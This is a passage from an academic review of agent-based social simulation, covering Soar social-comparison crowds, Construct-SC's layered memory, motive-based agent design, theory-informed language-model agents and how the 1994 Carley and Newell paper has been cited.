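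Language models' decisions also resemble people's only in part. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had language models repeat published experiments on business decisions. In one, participants forecast the next day's demand, and α measures how strongly they react to new figures. The best value is 0 when demand is stable and 0.94 when it is unstable. Like people, the models overreacted in the stable case and underreacted in the unstable one, but across the single-person experiments they were on average closer to the optimum than people were. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) likewise found that language-model agents converge on choices that maximise profit. Rewording the task or giving examples of human decisions made the agents more human-like, but did not reproduce the full variety of human behaviour.

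Averages can hide this lack of variety. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) discusses a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Simulated players reproduced the most common human guesses but made far fewer of the others.

This matters more for a group than for an individual. Suppose nine analysts vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. If all nine make the same errors, the vote is no more accurate than one analyst, and a simulation would wrongly show no benefit from working in a team.

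Training on human behaviour helps only partly. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) found that on one decision task it reproduced how often, and how strongly, people fall back on a worse strategy. It did so even though the text available to it does not fade and has no limit comparable to the about three or four items people can hold in mind.

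*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) separated two abilities, predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones and generating a whole series of choices alone. In a task where the better option changes partway through, Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama model, but the choices Llama generated looked more like the expected switch between options. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur kept to outdated rules more often than people do. Social simulations depend on generating choices, because the agents respond to what they and the others have already done, and a small departure from human behaviour can grow with every turn.

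## Models that gave agents knowledge of other people and groups, from 2006

The radar experiments varied how agents think, but the simulated analysts knew nothing about one another. Researchers who built detailed models of the mind seldom added such knowledge in a general form. Morgan and colleagues observe that programmers wrote special code whenever these agents had to deal with others, for instance to assign tasks in a simulated flight squadron. In 2006 Helmhout put agents built on ACT-R, John Anderson's cognitive architecture, into a simulated organisation. In 2007 Natalie Fridman and Gal Kaminka, at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, published a first program based on Festinger's theory of social comparison.

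### Social comparison in Soar

In Festinger's theory, people who compare themselves with similar others also try to reduce the differences they find. Fridman and Kaminka (2010), in *Towards a Computational Model of Social Comparison*, proposed this as a single mechanism for crowds, where earlier programs had needed one set of rules for evacuations and another for busy pavements. Their agent follows four steps:

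1. It scores how similar each agent in view is to itself.
2. It ignores any agent whose score lies outside a lower limit *S*min and an upper limit *S*max.
3. It picks the most similar agent that remains and lists the differences between them.
4. It acts to reduce a difference, with an effort of (*S*max − *S*min) / (*S*max − *S*), where *S* is the chosen agent's score.

Suppose the limits are 2 and 6, and three neighbours score 1, 4 and 5. The agent ignores the first and chooses the third, with an effort of 4/1 = 4. If the third walks away, it chooses the second, with an effort of 4/2 = 2. In a simulation of walking, effort determines speed, so an agent walks fastest to catch up with someone who is already very similar to it.

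Fridman and Kaminka built this into Soar in two ways. In the first, which is close to Festinger's own account, the agent compares itself with others only at an impasse. For example, if it has more than twenty places to walk to and no reason to prefer one, the tie creates a subgoal. In that subgoal, the agent ranks the destinations by what other agents have chosen and takes the top one. In the second, the agent compares itself with others on every cycle. Rules propose operators that would make it more like someone nearby, and these compete with the operators for its own task. A programmer can make the agent more or less sociable by changing which kind of operator it prefers.

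They tried both versions on a crowd whose members stand still and turn to look in different directions. All three people who watched the results thought the agents in the impasse version ignored each other. The task caused this, because an agent can always turn and so never runs out of operators. If preference rules settle which way to turn, the agent makes no comparison. If they don't, it reaches a new tie at every step and never gets beyond comparing.

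Fridman and Kaminka therefore dropped the impasse version. They concluded that keeping track of other agents belongs in the architecture and should run constantly, as learning does. In earlier Soar agents, everything social came from content added to the architecture. The pilot is weak evidence for such a large change, since a method that waits for impasses will fail on a task that has no useful ones. Fridman and Kaminka had better evidence from psychological studies, which found that people also compare themselves with others after a decision, to reassure themselves that it was right.

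In the constant version, agents also had to remember where others were standing and look back at them from time to time. This was necessary because an agent facing west that turns north to copy a neighbour can no longer see that neighbour.

For the main test, Fridman and Kaminka made three films of eleven of these agents in a virtual room. One blue agent turned left and right in each film. The ten red agents turned at random in one film, copied the blue agent almost at once in another, and followed the comparison rules in the third. Twelve viewers rated all three films after hearing a cover story about agents searching for a red dot on the walls, which kept their attention off imitation. Their ratings generally placed the comparison film between the other two. The median number of leaders they reported was 11 for the random film, which amounts to no leader, 3 for the comparison film and 1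 for the unison film.

Twelve other people watched a news clip of a real crowd standing, waiting and occasionally turning. They also rated its coordination and randomness between those of the random and unison films, and the median number of leaders they reported was 1.5. But they thought the people in the clip were about as closely related as the agents moving in unison.

Fridman and Kaminka did not directly compare the simulated crowd with the real one. The range between random and unison is wide, and agents that copied a neighbour half the time and turned at random otherwise would probably fall within it too. Similarity also meant little more than distance, because the agents treated the nearest neighbour as the most similar. Since the researchers set no upper limit on similarity, the effort formula gives practically the same value, 1, for everyone.

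Newell had doubted that Festinger's theory was fully social. An earlier paper by Fridman and Kaminka, *Comparing Human and Synthetic Group Behaviors*, credited his examination of Festinger's axioms in *Unified Theories of Cognition* as the first step towards a program. In the book, Newell argued that the axioms do not require active interaction, since one agent can watch and copy another that never notices. The simulated crowd fits this description. Its members know where their neighbours stand and which way they face, but not what those neighbours know or which groups they belong to.

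### Construct and the value of forgetting

Construct, a simulation that Carley introduced in 1991, deals with that kind of knowledge. Its agents exchange facts and prefer partners who are similar to them, have rare knowledge or are nearby. Each fact an agent learns changes which agents it resembles, and therefore which ones it is likely to talk to next.

To choose partners this way, an agent needs some idea of what the others know. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory. People remember some things themselves, and for other things they remember who or what to consult. Someone who can't repair a car, for example, knows to ask a mechanic. In Construct, each agent keeps a row of ones and zeros for every other agent, with one digit per fact. For *N* agents and *K* facts this takes about *N*²*K* digits, so doubling the population quadruples the memory needed.

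People cope with far larger populations without keeping such a file on everyone. In 2017 Morgan and colleagues therefore gave the agents in a new version, Construct-SC, three levels of memory:

- **Personal:** what the agent believes a particular individual knows.
- **Group:** what it believes members of a certain group know.
- **Global:** what it believes people in general know. This level comes from the "generalized other" of the philosopher George Herbert Mead.

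Every contact with a person, or news about them, strengthens the agent's memory of that person. The memory then fades, and the agent loses it once it falls below a threshold. The agent looks first for a memory of the person, then for a memory of the person's group, and uses the global memory if it finds neither.

An invented case shows how this works. A warehouse clerk wants to know who might have three pieces of information.

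| Colleague | Level the clerk uses | Forklift code | Returns policy | Delivery times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, met this morning | personal | yes | yes | no |
| Sam, a driver, last met in spring | group: drivers | no | no | yes |
| Lee, from an unfamiliar department | global | yes | no | no |

The clerk has forgotten Sam as an individual but will still go to Sam about a delivery. If Sam explained the returns policy in spring, the clerk has forgotten that too and will ask Tom instead. The group memory lets the clerk make a sensible guess about nearly everyone, but it also leads to mistakes about individuals.

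Morgan and colleagues ran 1,440 simulations, each with 200 agents and 400 facts, half with the old memory and half with the new one. Facts spread at about the same overall rate with both, but agents with three levels preferred their own group more strongly in nearly all conditions. This happened even when group membership was unrelated to what agents knew, unless the agents cared only about rare knowledge. The result resembles that of well-known experiments in which people favour their own group even though the researchers formed it on meaningless grounds.

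The researchers also checked both versions against eight known regularities of group behaviour. By their count, Construct reproduced four and Construct-SC all eight. Two of the extra four, that people judge others by social category and that transactive memory saves resources, are close to being built into the model. The other two, favouritism in arbitrary groups and greater variation over time in how cliquish groups improve at a task, are more informative. The comparison used published findings and no new data from people.

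The saving in memory is large. In the second experiment, which had up to 15,000 agents, 1,000 facts and ten groups, Morgan and colleagues calculated that an agent would remember at most 15 individuals. Including the ten groups, each agent would need about 25 rows instead of 15,000. The whole population would then need about 375 million digits instead of 225 billion, 600 times fewer. Construct-SC also ran faster at all four population sizes they tested, from 1,000 agents upwards.

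More realistic models of cognition usually need more computing, but Construct-SC needs less because its added realism is a limit on memory. Morgan and colleagues suggested that people behave as they do because finite memory forces them to rely on impressions of groups. That agrees with Carley and Newell's claim that limits and social knowledge together make an agent social, but the experiment did not separate the two, because Construct-SC added forgetting and group impressions together and no version had only one. Combining them still makes sense logically, since an agent that forgot people and had no impressions of groups would know little about most colleagues, and one that never forgot anybody would need the impressions only for strangers.

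The groups are simple. Every agent can see who belongs to which group, and agents cannot form, leave or misjudge a group. This design suits rough categories such as age better than friendships or factions.

### The call to start from social motives

Construct's agents know a lot about each other but have few reasons to talk. Dignum, Hofstede and Prada (2014), in *From Autistic to Social Agents*, argued that agent design should start with such reasons. They were writing for researchers on multi-agent systems, where several programs interact, and took up Kaminka's call from the year before for robots with more social intelligence. They criticized the common belief-desire-intention design, in which an agent forms a plan from its beliefs and goals. They thought that adding social modules to such an agent would not work, because people are social in all their reasoning and motivation.

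They proposed four basic motives, taken from the psychologist David McClelland. Achievement is the wish to reach goals, power is the wish to affect the world and other people, affiliation is the wish for good relationships, and avoidance is the wish to escape conflict and uncertainty. The motives can restrain one another, as when a wish for good relationships stops someone from dominating a group at all costs. Agents also belong to reference groups, which give them roles, values and norms for making quick decisions. For example, an office worker who gets hungry around half past twelve goes to the canteen without making a plan, out of habit and because the others go.

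Dignum and colleagues' main example is a reviewer with a deadline. Reviewing takes a lot of time and the penalty for lateness is small, so many reviewers would be late if they decided by weighing advantages against disadvantages. Dignum and colleagues say that reviewers generally deliver on time because it is the norm and they want to be respected members of the committee. An economist could count damage to a reviewer's reputation as a disadvantage of being late, but it would deter only reviewers who care about their reputation, which is the kind of motive that Dignum and colleagues wanted in the model.

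Carley and Newell's matrix starts with an agent alone at its task and adds social knowledge column by column, which is the order Dignum and colleagues rejected. The matrix can still be used for analysis, since imagining an agent without colleagues doesn't commit anyone to building it that way. Motives are a more serious problem, because a wish for company is neither a processing limit nor knowledge about the situation. The column for social goals covers only those that come from belonging to a group, and the row for emotion doesn't specify what the agent wants. Two agents in the same cell could therefore behave quite differently if one wanted friends and the other wanted power.

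Dignum and colleagues offered no program and gave no rule for weighing the four motives, which could therefore fit almost any behaviour. They came close to Construct-SC in thinking that an agent rarely needs a full model of someone else's mind, and that a customer, for example, can deal with a shopkeeper by knowing what shopkeepers generally do.

### Language-model agents designed from social theory

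A programmer who uses a language model no longer has to write this general knowledge about shopkeepers. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), including Carley, point out that agents built on language models start with extensive knowledge and assumptions about social behaviour from their training, whereas the usual agents in reinforcement learning start with none and learn from rewards. Group behaviour then depends on both what the agents already know and assume and whom they meet, so Ferrarotti and colleagues want researchers to study the two together.

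Social knowledge is not enough to make a group of programs social. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* (2025) argues that many systems built on large language models borrow the vocabulary of multi-agent research but lack autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment, which repeats part of the 2014 complaint. The simplest way to give an agent a social identity is to describe a character in its instructions, but *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) treats such descriptions as only a baseline for representing that identity.

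Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, went further and based an agent's whole decision process on psychology. They started from Albert Bandura's Social Cognitive Theory, which explains behaviour by the mutual influence of a person's thinking, actions and surroundings. The agent has three modules. The motivation module tracks needs, from food to company, that grow until an action satisfies them. The planning module lists possible actions and scores each one. The learning module stores experiences and retrieves those relevant to the present situation.

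The planning score is a weighted sum of how much the agent likes an action, how much it thinks others would approve and how feasible the action seems. The language model supplies all three values. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a hungry agent rates cooking at home 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and ordering delivery 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, cooking scores higher, 0.80 to 0.67. If feasibility counts for 80% and the other two for 10% each, delivery scores higher, 0.83 to 0.73.

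Yan and colleagues tested each module by removing it and comparing the agents with real data. The table shows their tests of the planning module, which used data on visits to friends in New York, and the learning module, which used data on travel during a pandemic.

| Measure | Real data | Full agent | Module removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: social visits as a share of trips | 15.4% | 12.3% | 23.3% |
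| Planning: median distance of a social visit | 5.02 km | 3.44 km | 8.06 km |
| Learning: relative mobility in week 3 | 0.225 | 0.297 | 0.630 |
| Learning: relative mobility in week 6 | 0.139 | 0.110 | 0.190 |

The full agent was closer to the real data every time, although its social visits were still about a third too short. To test the motivation module, the researchers used a week of movements by 159 people in Beijing. Without the module, the error in how widely the agents ranged rose from 0.023 to 0.371. An earlier program, Act2Loc, had already reached 0.024 on that measure, so the new design was barely better there. It improved much more on the sequence of the agents' intentions, where its error was 0.094, compared with 0.391 for Act2Loc. This matches the headline claim of an error up to 75% lower.

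These tests support the design as a whole more than its social part, because they measure where people go rather than how they treat each other, and none removes only the score for other people's approval. *Position: AI Agents Are Not (Yet) a Panacea for Social Simulation* (2026) adds that group results can depend heavily on technical choices, such as the order in which agents act and what they know at the start. It also warns that convincing role-play does not prove human-like behaviour, which is a good reason for caution about viewers' ratings of a simulated crowd too.

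Carley's other 2026 paper turns from the individual agent to the system around it. Ng, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026), in *Social Theory Should Be a Structural Prior for Agentic AI*, call groups of interacting agents, with or without people among them, Multi-Agent Social Systems. They describe these systems by how agents produce information, how they influence each other and who is connected to whom. Any model of such a system, they argue, should make four assumptions:

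- Agents follow different strategies.
- Their behaviour depends on their connections.
- The agents and the network change each other.
- The overall pattern keeps shifting.

In Carley and Newell's paper, social structure affects behaviour through each agent's beliefs. Here the network is a separate part of the model, which is an advantage because connections determine what an agent hears even if the agent is wrong about who it is connected to.

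Notes on the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website, also titled *Social theory should be a structural prior for agentic AI*, describe a test using data from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. The data cover about 2.1 million posts and 39,700 agents between 31 January and 8 February 2026. Well-connected agents and those on the edge of the network gained karma, the forum's measure of approval, in different ways, and the distribution of karma changed from day to day. Neither result is surprising, because agents with many replies are likely to attract more votes, and the forum had opened only on 28 January, so its statistics would have shifted in any case. People also steered some of the accounts. The data show that a model with identical, independent agents would be wrong, but a modeller could learn that without any particular social theory.

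### Who used the 1994 paper

Several of these ideas resemble Carley and Newell's, but few of the works that contain them cite the 1994 paper.

| Work | Cites the 1994 paper | Closest connection |
|---|---|---|
| Carley, Prietula and Lin, 1998 | yes | source for the agent's limits |
| Carley, 1999 | yes | source for interaction as the basic social act |
| Fridman and Kaminka, earlier paper, and Fridman and Kaminka, 2010 | no | Newell's 1990 book |
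| Dignum and colleagues, 2014 | no | none |
| Morgan and colleagues, 2017 | no | Carley as co-author |
| Yan and colleagues, 2025 | no | none |
| Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025 | yes | a history of the field |

The two early citations come from Carley's own work, and the third comes from historians. Fridman and Kaminka come closest to showing indirect influence, since they took Newell's analysis of Festinger from the book that preceded the paper. Morgan and colleagues cite a different work from 1994, *Artificial Social Intelligence*, a review Carley wrote with six others. Dignum and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues, started from McClelland and Bandura and seem to have reached similar ideas independently.

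Carley's name also links the two 2026 papers to the earlier research, but both emphasise other foundations. Ng and colleagues build on mathematical models of how opinions spread and on sociological theories of roles and networks. Ferrarotti and colleagues refer to the old debate in psychology over whether the person or the situation determines behaviour. That debate has much the same two sides as the matrix, so it is a plausible source for both the matrix and their paper. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) does cite some older simulation research, in the form of Macy and Willer's review of agent-based models.

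Holme and Tsvetkova place Carley and Newell, along with the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver, in the tradition of symbolic AI, which tried to reproduce reasoning with explicit symbols and rules. They call the Plural-Soar chapter "prescient" and mention the 1994 paper in a parenthesis, as expanding the chapter's list of capabilities. Today's language models descend from the other main tradition, connectionism, which builds intelligence from networks of simple units. Holme and Tsvetkova say that social scientists adopt each new technology quickly and that the resulting lines of research develop side by side. This may help explain why designers of language-model agents overlook the paper.

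The classification suits Soar better than it suits the matrix, because the matrix's rows and columns don't require an agent to run on rules. A researcher could use them to describe a neural network or a person.
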